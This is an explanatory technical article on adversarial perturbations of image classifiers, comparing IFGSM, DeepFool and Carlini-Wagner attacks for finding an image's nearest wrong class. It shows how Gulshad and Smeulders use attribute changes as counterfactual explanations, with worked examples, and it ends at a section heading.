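# Using adversarial perturbations to move an image to its nearest wrong class and read the change in attributes

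## What does it mean to move an image to a counter-class?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image's pixels that makes an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) give a wrong answer. Most research treats these perturbations as a weakness to exploit or repair. In 2019 and 2020, Sadaf Gulshad and Arnold Smeulders, joined by two colleagues for the 2019 papers, used them to explain why a classifier chose one class over another.

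The leading example in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2020) is how a person would justify calling a bird a Cardinal. The person would say that it has a crested head and a red beak, and could add that with a plain head and a black beak it would be a Pine Grosbeak. The method aims to get both parts of this explanation from a neural network. It perturbs the photograph of the Cardinal until the network assigns it to a wrong class, here Pine Grosbeak, which is called the counter-class. A second model predicts named visual attributes for the photograph before and after the perturbation. If its values for "crested head" and "red beak" fall while those for "plain head" and "black beak" rise, these changes are the explanation.

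To a person, the perturbed photograph still shows a bird with a crest and a red beak. Only the outputs of the two models change, so the "plain head" in the explanation is a prediction that nobody can check by looking at the picture.

### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list of 150,528 numbers, which one can also think of as a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual form of a classifier on that space. The layers of the network turn the image $x$ into one raw score per class; these scores are the logits, $Z(x)_i$. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the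 largest:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}, \qquad C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$$

Suppose a network that classifies images into three bird species gives a photograph a logit of 5 for Cardinal, 3 for Pine Grosbeak and 1 for Herring Gull. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the network predicts Cardinal. Because the softmax keeps the order of the logits, the logits alone determine the prediction. Pine Grosbeak, with the second-highest logit, is the runner-up class.

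Moving an image to a counter-class means changing its pixel values until it crosses the decision boundary between its current class and the counter-class. A decision boundary is the set of images on which two classes tie for the highest logit. For example, crossing one might change the network's prediction from "Cardinal" to "Pine Grosbeak". A network that classifies 200 species has 199 wrong classes for each photograph, and the photograph is closer to some of them than to others.

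That distance depends on how one measures a change. Write $\delta$ for the list of differences between the perturbed image and the original. Two measures, or norms, dominate the literature on images:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many numbers change. The two can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Shifting every number in the 224-by-224 picture by 0.01 gives an l∞ size of 0.01 and an l2 size of about 3.9, while changing only one number, from 0 to 1, gives a size of 1 under both. A class can therefore be the closest under one norm and not under the other. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

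Gulshad and Smeulders measure the perturbation with the l∞ norm and cap it at a budget, ε, of 0.01, 0.06 or 0.12. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest budget lets each pixel value change by about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The largest allows about thirty steps, which a viewer may well notice as grain.

### Adversarial examples, with and without a destination

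An adversarial example is an image changed in this way so that the classifier gets it wrong, although it still looks like the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that the same perturbation can fool a second network trained on different images, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that making such images takes little computation. They calculated the gradient, which indicates whether raising each pixel value would increase the network's error, and moved every value one tiny step in whichever direction increased it. This changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a prominent network of the time.

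The problem persists in newer networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is still about a picture of a panda that a network misnames after a change no human eye can detect, and according to its title, the weakness affects most convolutional networks. ResNet-152, the network in the Amsterdam experiments, is convolutional.

In a targeted attack, someone picks a wrong class $t$ in advance and searches for a nearby image $x'$ with $C(x') = t$. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. Gulshad and Smeulders use "directed perturbation" for both, although it sounds like a synonym for the targeted kind. Their 2020 paper applies the phrase to several attack methods. The extended version, *Counterfactual attribute-based visual explanations for classification* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021), applies it to both targeted and untargeted results. In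 the 2020 experiments, nobody chooses Pine Grosbeak as the target. The procedure repeats small gradient steps that make the true class less likely, and the image's final class depends on where those steps lead.

For an explanation the destination matters, so it helps to say exactly what "closest counter-class" could mean. For each wrong class $c$, let $\rho_c(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier answer $c$. The closest counter-class is the one with the smallest such cost:

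$$\rho_c(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : C(x+\delta) = c\}, \qquad c^* = \arg\min_{c \neq C(x)} \rho_c(x)$$

One could look for the nearest wrong class, $c^*$, by running a targeted attack at every wrong class and keeping the successful one with the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for that search. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label, so a change that meets this definition moves the image into $c^*$. A change that only stays within a fixed size limit may or may not do so.

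### Attributes, and two kinds of class

An attribute is a visual property that people can name and that helps tell classes apart, such as "red beak" or "striped wing". An attribute vector lists how strongly each attribute belongs to a class. Human annotators supplied one vector for each class in the datasets used in these experiments. Caltech-UCSD Birds, a collection of bird photographs, has 200 species and 312 attributes. Animals with Attributes 2 has 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. The Large Attribute Dataset, which includes fruit as well as animals, has 230 classes and 359 attributes.

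A class vector summarizes a whole class, so it can fit individual members badly. For example, male and female Mallards look quite different but share one vector. The second model predicts attribute values from each photograph, then assigns the photograph to the class whose vector is nearest to those values.

The animal collection is coarse-grained because its classes, such as zebra and wolf, differ in many obvious ways. The bird collection is fine-grained because two species may share their wing colour, tail length and nearly everything else. A contrast with a neighbouring class is most useful for fine-grained classes, where someone might wonder which of two species the picture shows. Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) argue that a single attribute can separate two coarse classes, whereas separating two fine-grained ones takes many. This is not obvious, since species that share most attributes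 could also differ in just a few, and the Cardinal and Pine Grosbeak in their own example seem to differ in head and beak.

### From a study of failures to a form of explanation

The method began as research into why adversarial examples fool deep networks. In April 2019, Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues studied this question in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, partly in the hope of detecting attacks and defending against them. For a clean photograph of a painted bunting, their attribute model predicted a red belly and a blue head. For the perturbed photograph, it predicted a white belly and a white head, and the image was classified as a herring gull. They ran both untargeted attacks and targeted ones, in which they chose a wrong class at random as the target.

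In October, the same four researchers followed up with *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019), in which they used only the untargeted procedure. They argued that adversarial examples are worth studying even where no adversary exists, because they show how a network fails. They examined how attacks change attribute values on a standard network and on a robust one, meaning one trained on perturbed images so that small perturbations change its predictions less often. They also proposed a numerical measure of that robustness. Their conclusion contains the first explicit statement that the attribute values of a misclassified image indicate which wrong class it was assigned to.

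The January 2020 paper kept most of the October 2019 study's method but changed its purpose. Gulshad and Smeulders used the same network, perturbation rule, budgets and datasets, and the accuracies they report on clean images match the earlier ones to two decimal places. They renamed the "wrong class" the "counter-class" and used the misclassification as the second half of an explanation. They also added a search for real photographs from the counter-class whose attributes resemble those of the perturbed image. They published the work at a multimedia conference in Dublin that June, and the 2021 article appeared in a journal issue for the conference's best papers. By then they were using the established term "counterfactual explanation", which means a statement of what would have to differ in the input for the model's output to change. Gulshad's doctoral thesis, *Explainable robustness for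 visual classification* (2022), opens with the same combination of attributes and perturbations.

A researcher who studies failures can learn something from any wrong class, but now that the purpose is explanation, the choice of class matters. Saying that a Cardinal would be a Pine Grosbeak if its head were plain is informative because the two are plausible alternatives. The 2019 example of the painted bunting, a small songbird that was moved to a gull class, would make a poor explanation even if every attribute were correct.

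### Why attributes and not saliency maps

Most tools for explaining image classifiers at the time produced saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of a picture that support the classifier's decision. Gulshad and her co-authors argue against them with a recurring example. A network correctly labels a clean photograph of a red-winged blackbird, but after a perturbation it labels the bird a red-faced cormorant. The saliency maps for the two decisions look much alike, so a person who saw only the maps could not tell that the network had made a mistake. The attributes do change, with "orange wing" falling and "red head" rising.

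The maps might agree because a map shows where the support lies but not how the network interpreted it. If the network uses the same region in both cases, the maps should coincide even though the decisions differ. Gulshad and Smeulders add that the difference between two species may lie in a colour or texture, or spread over much of the body, where no highlighted patch can isolate it. They also point out in their 2021 article that a map can only mark what is present, while the contrast with a counter-class is largely about what is absent.

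The evidence for the comparison is weaker than the argument for it. The blackbird appears in both 2019 papers and again in 2020 and 2021, but none of these papers reports how often the maps for correct and fooled decisions look alike. Gulshad and colleagues do cite earlier studies in support, including one that found identical maps for inputs on which the network gave different answers. The attribute list for the perturbed blackbird includes both "black head" and "red head", so the model can predict attributes that no single bird would have together.

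Besides saliency maps, another alternative to perturbation is to swap regions between photographs. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain why a network classifies a photograph as a Crested Auklet rather than a Red Faced Cormorant by finding a region in a cormorant photograph that would change the network's answer if pasted into the auklet photograph. Gulshad and Smeulders share the motive but object that the swap needs two photographs with matching pose, scale and lighting, and that such pairs take a lot of work to find. Perturbation needs no second photograph, but people can't recognise anything in the perturbation itself, whereas they can look at a pasted region and judge it.

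### The two claims

The case for the method rests on two claims in the conclusion of the 2020 paper. The first is that a directed perturbation moves the image to the closest counter-class, which is also the most important one for explaining that image. But "closest" has more than one meaning here. The perturbation works on pixels, where closeness is measured by $\rho_c(x)$. Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) define the closeness of classes by the similarity of their attributes, and a reader of the explanation will probably think of birds that look alike. The closest class may differ between these meanings. Both 2019 papers say that on the two coarse-grained collections a perturbed image does not always end up in the most similar class.

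The second claim is that the attributes that changed most indicate which wrong class the image reached. The perturbation fools the general classifier, an ordinary network that predicts the class directly. A second model, the attribute-based classifier, predicts attributes from the general classifier's internal features, and Gulshad and colleagues state that the attack does not target it. The two classifiers can disagree about the same perturbed photograph. For the claim to hold, someone who saw only the changed attributes must be able to name the class that the general classifier chose.

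## How do perturbation methods find the closest wrong class?

When every logit is a linear function of the pixel values, one formula gives the closest wrong class exactly. A deep network's logits are not linear, so researchers have to search for that class. Their methods differ in what they minimise and in whether someone chooses the target class beforehand, and they can move the same image to different classes. A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens.

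### A worked example with four classes

In a simple example, an image consists of two numbers, and a classifier with linear logits has four classes, A to D. We measure each number as a change from its starting value, so the unperturbed image is at (0, 0). The classifier assigns this image to A, whose logit is higher than those of B, C and D by 1, 2 and 2.4, so B is the runner-up.

B, C and D each also have a weight difference from A, a pair of values that give how much the class's logit gains on A's when the first or second number rises by 1. B's weight difference is (−0.5, 0), so lowering the first number by 1 closes the gap by 0.5, and changing the second number doesn't affect it. C's weight difference is (−4, 0) and D's is (3, 3).

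A class $k$ ties with A once it has made up its gap, $g_k$. Under the l2 norm, the shortest way to the tie runs along the weight difference $v_k$, and every unit of distance closes the gap by the length of $v_k$. Under the l∞ norm, a perturbation of size 1 can change both numbers by 1 at the same time, so every unit closes the gap by the sum of the absolute values in $v_k$, written $\|v_k\|_1$. The distances to the tie are therefore:

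$$d_2(k) = \frac{g_k}{\|v_k\|_2}, \qquad d_\infty(k) = \frac{g_k}{\|v_k\|_1}$$

The l2 formula is standard geometry. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) includes it as a lemma and assumes an adversary picks the class with the smallest distance.

| Class | Gap to A | Weight difference from A | l2 distance to a tie with A | l∞ distance to a tie with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
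| B | 1 | (−0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | (−4, 0) | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| D | 2.4 | (3, 3) | 0.57 | **0.4** |

B's logit is the closest to A's, but B is the farthest class because its logit rises so slowly relative to A's as the image moves. The nearest class is C in l2 and D in l∞. The image reaches D at the same point, (0.4, 0.4), under both norms, but that point is 0.57 from the origin in l2 and only 0.4 in l∞.

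The classifier also never predicts the runner-up, B, for any image. B ties with A only once the first number falls by 2, and by then C leads both by 6 points. The distance $\rho_B$ to B, in the notation of the previous section, is therefore infinite, and the 2 in the table is only the distance to a tie for second place. Someone who took the second-highest score as the closest alternative would choose a class that no perturbation can reach. These numbers are contrived, but a ranking of logits can't rule out the same problem in a real network.

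The range of allowed pixel values also affects which class is nearest. Suppose the second number is already at its maximum, like a fully white pixel. Reaching D then requires raising the first number alone by 0.8, so C becomes the nearest class under both norms.

### IFGSM

Gulshad and Smeulders used the iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced it as the "basic iterative method" in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They wanted to know whether adversarial images would still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone.

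The method starts from the cross-entropy loss, $J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is low when the network gives class $y$ a high probability. Close to the image, one can approximate the loss by a linear function, where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$:

$$J(x + \delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

If no value may change by more than ε, each term of the sum is largest when $\delta_i = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(g_i)$. Taking that step once gives the fast gradient sign method of 2014. But the gradient changes as the image moves, so the single large step follows directions that soon go out of date. IFGSM takes small steps of size α instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

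$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{i+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x^{i} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{i}, y)\right)\right\}$$

Here $y$ is the true class. The clipping keeps every value within ε of where it began and within the range of a valid image. On the scale from 0 to 255 that Kurakin and colleagues used, the rule for one pixel value is:

$$\text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'\} = \min\left\{255,\; x + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x - \varepsilon,\; x'\}\right\}$$

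With a budget ε of 8, a pixel value of 100 stays between 92 and 108, and a value of 250 stays between 242 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, or 20 steps for a budget of 16. They chose this number to let the image reach the edge of the budget without making the experiments too slow.

To turn this into a targeted attack, one replaces the true class with the chosen class $t$ and changes the plus sign to a minus:

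$$x^{i+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x^{i} - \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{i}, t)\right)\right\}$$

Each step now lowers the loss of $t$. Kurakin and colleagues chose as $t$ the class that the network considered least likely, because they had found that untargeted steps on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, could produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) lists a randomly chosen class as another option. For an explanation, confusing two sled dogs is the interesting result, so a search for counter-classes has to target wrong classes that the network considers likely.

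The 2020 paper by Gulshad and Smeulders uses the untargeted equation, which contains the true class but no counter-class. Their claim that the image moves to the closest counter-class therefore depends on an assumption about where untargeted steps lead. Gulshad and colleagues had already made this assumption in April 2019. In their experiments, targeted attacks on randomly chosen classes lowered accuracy less than untargeted attacks did. They explained that a random target may lie very far away, whereas an untargeted attack takes the image to the nearest wrong class. The first half of this explanation is enough to explain the difference. An untargeted attack succeeds if the image lands in any wrong class, so it would beat an attack on a random class even if the image usually ended up in the second- or third-nearest one.

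### Why untargeted steps can miss the nearest class

Writing out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows what the untargeted steps actually follow. The loss equals $-Z(x)_y + \log \sum_k e^{Z(x)_k}$, and differentiating this gives:

$$\nabla_x J(x, y) = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left(\nabla_x Z(x)_k - \nabla_x Z(x)_y\right)$$

Each term in brackets is the direction in which one wrong class gains on the true class fastest. The gradient is the sum of these directions over all the wrong classes, each weighted by the probability $p_k$ that the network currently gives the class. The sum doesn't compare distances to the class boundaries, so a class with a low probability has little influence on the direction even if its boundary is the closest.

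In the four-class example, the softmax gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.63, 0.23, 0.08 and 0.06. The weighted sum of the weight differences is about (−0.28, 0.17), so the signs are (−, +). IFGSM lowers the first number and raises the second by the same amount at every step. D's logit doesn't change, because it loses 3 points per unit from the first number and gains 3 from the second, while C gains 4 points per unit. The signs stay the same along the way, and the image crosses into C at an l∞ distance of 0.5.

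Class D is 0.4 away in the same norm. With a budget of 0.45, untargeted IFGSM leaves the image in A, and an experimenter would record a failed attack even though D was within reach. A run targeted at D steps with signs (+, +) and reaches it at a distance of 0.4. The update rule therefore finds the nearest class in this example only if that class is specified as the target.

IFGSM also keeps raising the loss until the steps run out, without looking for a small perturbation or stopping at the first class boundary the image crosses. The image could pass through one wrong class and finish in another, so a run with a budget of 0.12 may end in a different class from a run with 0.01. Gulshad and Smeulders list the three budgets among their implementation details, but not α, the number of steps or a rule for stopping early. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to guess these settings, and the counter-class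 may depend on the guess.

Kurakin and colleagues caution that none of their methods guarantees a wrong answer. The methods can fail when a network is almost certain of the true class, because the probabilities $p_k$ of all the other classes are then close to zero and, by the formula above, so is the gradient. A computer may round the gradient to exactly zero, in which case its sign is also zero and the image does not change. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) documents this in networks trained long past their best test result. Many gradients away from the decision boundary were zero, which made the fast gradient sign method much less useful for measuring the distance to the boundary.

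### DeepFool

DeepFool, the algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard proposed in 2015, does compare distances. It applies the formula from the four-class example to a network by treating the logits as linear around the current image. The gradients then take the place of the weights. With $y$ as the original class, the algorithm first computes how far away a tie with each other class would be, and chooses the class with the smallest result:

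$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \neq y} \frac{\left|Z(x)_k - Z(x)_y\right|}{\left\|\nabla Z(x)_k - \nabla Z(x)_y\right\|_2}$$

The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator is the rate at which the gap closes. The algorithm then projects the image onto the tie with the chosen class, which means moving it straight there by the shortest route:

$$r = \frac{\left|Z(x)_{\hat{l}} - Z(x)_y\right|}{\left\|\nabla Z(x)_{\hat{l}} - \nabla Z(x)_y\right\|_2^2}\left(\nabla Z(x)_{\hat{l}} - \nabla Z(x)_y\right)$$

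In the four-class example, this selects C and gives $r = \frac{2}{16}(-4, 0) = (-0.5, 0)$. The perturbed image is exactly on the boundary with C, so Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. lengthen the final perturbation by 2 percent to push it across.

For a linear classifier, the smallest of the distances that DeepFool compares is always the correct distance to the nearest wrong class, though others can be misleading, as B's is. A has the highest logit until the image reaches the first tie between A and another class, so at that point the other class shares the highest logit.

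The linear approximation of a network holds only near the point where it is computed, so DeepFool checks the label after each projection. If the label has not changed, it recomputes all the gaps and gradients at the new point, chooses a class again and projects again. The final class may therefore differ from the first one chosen. In the experiments in *DeepFool*, the label changed in fewer than three rounds.

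The same procedure works for other norms. For l∞, it divides the gap by the l1 norm of the gradient difference and changes every pixel value by the resulting amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient difference at that value. In the example, this version selects D and moves the image to (0.4, 0.4). It was available to Gulshad and Smeulders as an untargeted method that estimates which class is nearest in the norm they used.

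Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors warn that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation, because it makes the best move from the current point and never reconsiders an earlier one. A small change to the four-class example shows how this can lead to the wrong class. Suppose C's logit gains on A's at 4 points per unit near the image but more slowly further out, so that at (−0.5, 0) C still trails by 0.2 and gains only 1 point per unit. DeepFool makes its first projection towards C and finds that the label is still A. From the new point, it estimates that C is 0.2 away and D is 0.92 away, so it continues towards C and stops at (−0.7, 0), a total l2 distance of 0.7. D was only 0.57 from the original image, but DeepFool compares distances only from the current point.

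*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) checks DeepFool's perturbations against two conditions that the smallest perturbation must meet. It must end on the decision boundary, so that any shorter version of it fails to change the label, and it must meet the boundary at a right angle. A perturbation that fails either condition is not the smallest, but one that meets both may still not lead to the nearest class. For example, the move to (−0.7, 0) ends on C's boundary with A and meets it at a right angle, but D is closer.

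### Carlini and Wagner's objective and the best case

Carlini and Wagner always name a target class $t$ and make the size of the perturbation part of what they minimise. The condition that the classifier must answer $t$ is hard for an optimiser to handle directly, since the answer jumps from one class to another. They replace it with a function that changes smoothly and reaches zero when $t$ has caught up with its strongest rival:

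$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta) \quad \text{with } x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The number κ sets how far the target class's score must exceed the next highest score. Carlini and Wagner use 0, so the loss stops pushing the image towards the target once the target ties for the highest score. The constant $c$ sets how much reaching the target counts relative to keeping the change to the image small. If $c$ is too small, the optimiser keeps the change small and never reaches the target.

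Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack measures distance by the squared l2 norm. For class C in the example, lowering the first number by $s$ then gives an objective of $s^2 + c(2 - 4s)$ until the image reaches the tie. This objective is lowest at $s = 2c$. With $c = 0.1$ the optimiser stops at 0.2, where the image is still in A. From $c = 0.25$ upwards it stops at 0.5, exactly on the tie with C. In a real network, a large $c$ is harmful because the optimiser's first steps then reduce $f$ quickly without limiting the distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ that works, trying 20 values for each image.

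The size of the perturbation also depends on how pixel values are kept valid and on the choice of $f$. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they optimise a new variable $w$ and set the pixel to $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$. They also compared seven versions of $f$. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the mean l2 perturbation for the easiest target was 2.46 with the cross-entropy loss, which IFGSM also uses, and 1.94 with a function based on logit gaps.

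Carlini and Wagner treat the l∞ norm differently because it depends only on the largest change to any pixel. An optimiser that shrinks one pixel's change gets no information about another that is almost as large, so it can alternate between shrinking one and the other. Their method penalises every change above a threshold, lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all changes fall below it, and stops when they no longer all fit.

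The objective finds a small perturbation that moves the image to one given class. To find the nearest class, Carlini and Wagner repeat the attack for every wrong class and keep the easiest, which they call the best case. They also report an average case, with a random target, and a worst case, with the hardest target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mean l2 perturbation was 0.17 in the best case, 0.33 in the average case and 0.51 in the worst, three times the best. In the four-class example, the best-case procedure returns C in l2 and D in l∞, and the attack targeting B fails however long it runs.

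This search finds considerably smaller perturbations than DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's mean l2 perturbation was 0.85, five times the best-case figure. On ImageNet, it was 0.91, compared with 0.32. DeepFool's perturbations are therefore often far from minimal. It may still have reached the nearest wrong class by a longer route, so these sizes don't measure how often it picks a different class.

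Carlini and Wagner also ran IFGSM as a best-case search, targeting each class in turn and looking for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, this search reached an l∞ perturbation of 0.0078, slightly smaller than the 0.0092 of their own attack. On MNIST it was slightly worse, at 0.14 against 0.13. IFGSM is therefore a good way to measure distance for easy targets. Gulshad and Smeulders left out the loop over classes and the search over budgets.

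Even a best-case search does not prove that a class is the nearest. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to a class, because a better attack might find a smaller perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) treats every attack's result as such a bound. If the optimiser does well against class C and badly against class D, the comparison will favour C even when D is closer.

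### Four answers to "which class is nearest?"

For one image and one linear classifier, the methods and measures above give these answers:

| How one chooses the class | Answer |
|---|---|
| Second-highest logit | B |
| Smallest l2 perturbation | C |
| Smallest l∞ perturbation | D |
| Where untargeted IFGSM arrives | C |

All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things. "Nearest" is defined only once the norm is stated, and finding the nearest class also requires a search method that can find it. Gulshad and Smeulders state both the norm, l∞, and the search method, untargeted IFGSM. But in the example, D is the nearest class under that norm and the search ends in C, so stating both is not enough if the search does not minimise the norm.

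Changing the loss does not remove the problem. Some untargeted attacks use a margin loss, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. As *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes, these attacks reselect the strongest wrong class at every step. In the four-class example, the attack targets B first. Once the first number has fallen by about 0.29, C overtakes B, so the attack switches to C, which it reaches at 0.5. It never targets D because D's logit is never the highest among the wrong classes.

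*Opportunistic Target Selection* proposes fixing one target class early, for attackers who can see a model's outputs but not its gradients. With one of the attacks in the paper, half the runs had settled on a target by about the twelfth iteration. That target did not have to be the ideal one, because any reachable class was enough for the attack to succeed. This standard is sensible for causing an error but too low for an explanation, where the identity of the class is the result.

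### What the search costs when there are many classes

Counting gradient computations is a fair way to compare how much computation the methods need, since each gradient requires a pass back through the whole network. The counts below are for one photograph from the 200-species bird collection, using the settings described above.

| Method | Calculation | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted IFGSM | 20 steps | 20 |
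| DeepFool over all classes | 3 rounds × 200 logits | 600 |
| Targeted IFGSM at every wrong class, one budget | 199 classes × 20 steps | 3,980 |
| Carlini and Wagner's best case | 199 classes × 20 values of $c$ × 10,000 steps | 39,800,000 |

All but the first of these grow with the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the other three would each take about five times as much computation.

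The last figure could usually be cut to a tenth, since Carlini and Wagner report that their optimiser came within 5 percent of its final result in 1,000 steps in 92 percent of cases. They also ran hundreds of l2 attacks at once on a graphics processor, and no attack in their experiments took longer than a few minutes per image. Even so, on ImageNet they sampled 100 target classes at random and took the easiest, instead of running the full search. This gives a reasonable estimate of how small a perturbation can be, but it would be useless for an explanation because the sample has only about a one-in-ten chance of including the nearest class.

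DeepFool's published times are lower than expected from the table. On GoogLeNet, which sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it took 800 milliseconds per image, ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method. Computing a thousand gradients one after another would have taken far longer, so the version that Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors timed must have saved work, perhaps by computing gradients together or by considering fewer classes. The difference matters because a search over fewer classes can leave out the nearest one.

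A well-chosen shortlist of classes loses much less than a random sample. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) compares attacks on a few preselected classes with attacks on all of them. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, three targets gave 99.49 percent of the full attack's reliability in 3.11 percent of the time, and five gave 99.82 percent in 5.07 percent. With only ten classes, three targets took about a third of the full time. The reliability percentages measure how well the shortened attack tests a network's robustness, so a shortlist could score well and still omit the nearest class for some photographs, as long as the attack could reach another class on the list.

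How the classes are ranked for the shortlist also matters. In the four-class example, a shortlist of two ranked by logit contains B and C but not D, while DeepFool's ratio, with the l1 norm in the denominator, ranks D first. For one bird photograph and one budget, ranking the species by this ratio would take 200 gradient computations, and running targeted IFGSM at the top five would take another 100, for a total of 300. The full search over 199 species takes 3,980. For the 5,794 test photographs in the bird collection, the shortlist would take about 1.7 million gradient computations, the full search about 23 million, and the untargeted procedure of 2020 about 116,000.

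## How are attributes read from the perturbed image?

To get attributes such as "black beak" from the perturbed image, the attribute-based classifier converts the general classifier's internal features into one value per attribute.

### Structured joint embeddings

Akata, Reed and colleagues (2014) developed the technique behind this conversion, called structured joint embeddings, in *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification*. They wanted it for zero-shot classification, which means recognising classes without any training images of them. For example, a program trained without photographs of Pine Grosbeaks could still recognise one if it could detect plain heads and black beaks and had a list of the species' attributes.

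In this technique, the image enters as a list of features, θ(x), which are values from one of a network's last layers. The class enters as its attribute vector, φ(y). A matrix of learned weights, W, connects the two and gives a compatibility score:

$$F(x, y; W) = \theta(x)^\top W \varphi(y)$$

The first part of this product, $\theta(x)^\top W$, is a list with one number per attribute. Gulshad and Smeulders treat it as the image's predicted attributes:

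$$A(x) = \theta(x)^\top W$$

The score then multiplies each predicted value by the class's value for the same attribute and adds up the results. It is high when the predictions are high for the attributes that the class has. The matrix W has a row for each of the D features and a column for each of the E attributes. The features are usually the 2,048 values that ResNet-152 passes to its final layer, in which case W contains 638,976 weights for the 312 bird attributes.

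Training adjusts W until the right class outscores the others. For a photograph $x_n$ of class $y_n$, Akata and colleagues give each wrong class $y$ this loss:

$$\ell(x_n, y_n, y) = \Delta(y_n, y) + F(x_n, y; W) - F(x_n, y_n; W)$$

Δ is 1 for a wrong class, and only positive losses count. A wrong class therefore costs nothing once the right one leads it by at least 1 point. Otherwise, the training procedure takes the wrong class with the largest loss and updates the weights, with η as the learning rate:

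$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\theta(x_n)\left[\varphi(y_n) - \varphi(y)\right]^\top$$

An invented example with four attributes shows the effect. The attributes are crested head, red beak, plain head and black beak, in that order. Cardinal has the class vector (1, 1, 0, 0) and Pine Grosbeak has (0, 0, 1, 1). Suppose that early in training the model predicts 0.5 for all four attributes of a Cardinal photograph. Both classes then score 1, so the loss is 1. The update adds a multiple of (1, 1, −1, −1) to the prediction, where the multiple is η times the squared length of the feature list. If the multiple is 0.3, the prediction becomes (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2). Cardinal now scores 1.6 and Pine Grosbeak 0.4, so the loss is zero.

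The four papers by Gulshad and her co-authors swap the last two terms of the loss, so minimising it would lower the score of the right class. This is probably a misprint, because the update rule in their April 2019 paper raises that score, as the original does.

### What the training does and does not teach

Nothing in this procedure tells the model whether a particular photograph shows a red beak. It learns only from the photograph's class and the class vectors. If W starts at zero, one can add up all the updates and write the predicted attributes of any image as:

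$$A(x) = \sum_t \eta_t \left(\theta(x)^\top \theta(x_t)\right)\left[\varphi(y_t) - \varphi(y'_t)\right]^\top$$

Here $x_t$ is the training photograph at update $t$, $y_t$ is its class and $y'_t$ is the wrong class whose score the update lowered. Every prediction is thus a weighted sum of differences between class vectors, and training photographs with features like those of the new image have the most weight. Two attributes that have the same value in every class vector therefore get the same prediction for every image. If all the crested species in a collection had red beaks and no other species did, the model's predictions for "crest" and "red beak" would always match. The model can separate the two attributes only if the collection includes a species with just one of them.

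The zero-shot results are the best evidence that such a matrix can still pick up real attributes. Akata and colleagues trained it on 150 bird species and tested it on 50 others. It identified the species correctly 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 37.8 percent when the class vectors contained only 0s and 1s, which can't record differences of degree. For the attribute "big", a rat and a monkey both get 0 on the binary scale and a whale gets 1, whereas the finer scale might give them 2, 10 and 90.

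Gulshad and Smeulders also use the finer values, but they train and test on the same 200 species. A matrix can be accurate on that task however it separates the species, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the "red beak" value depends on the beak.

### One set of features, two outputs

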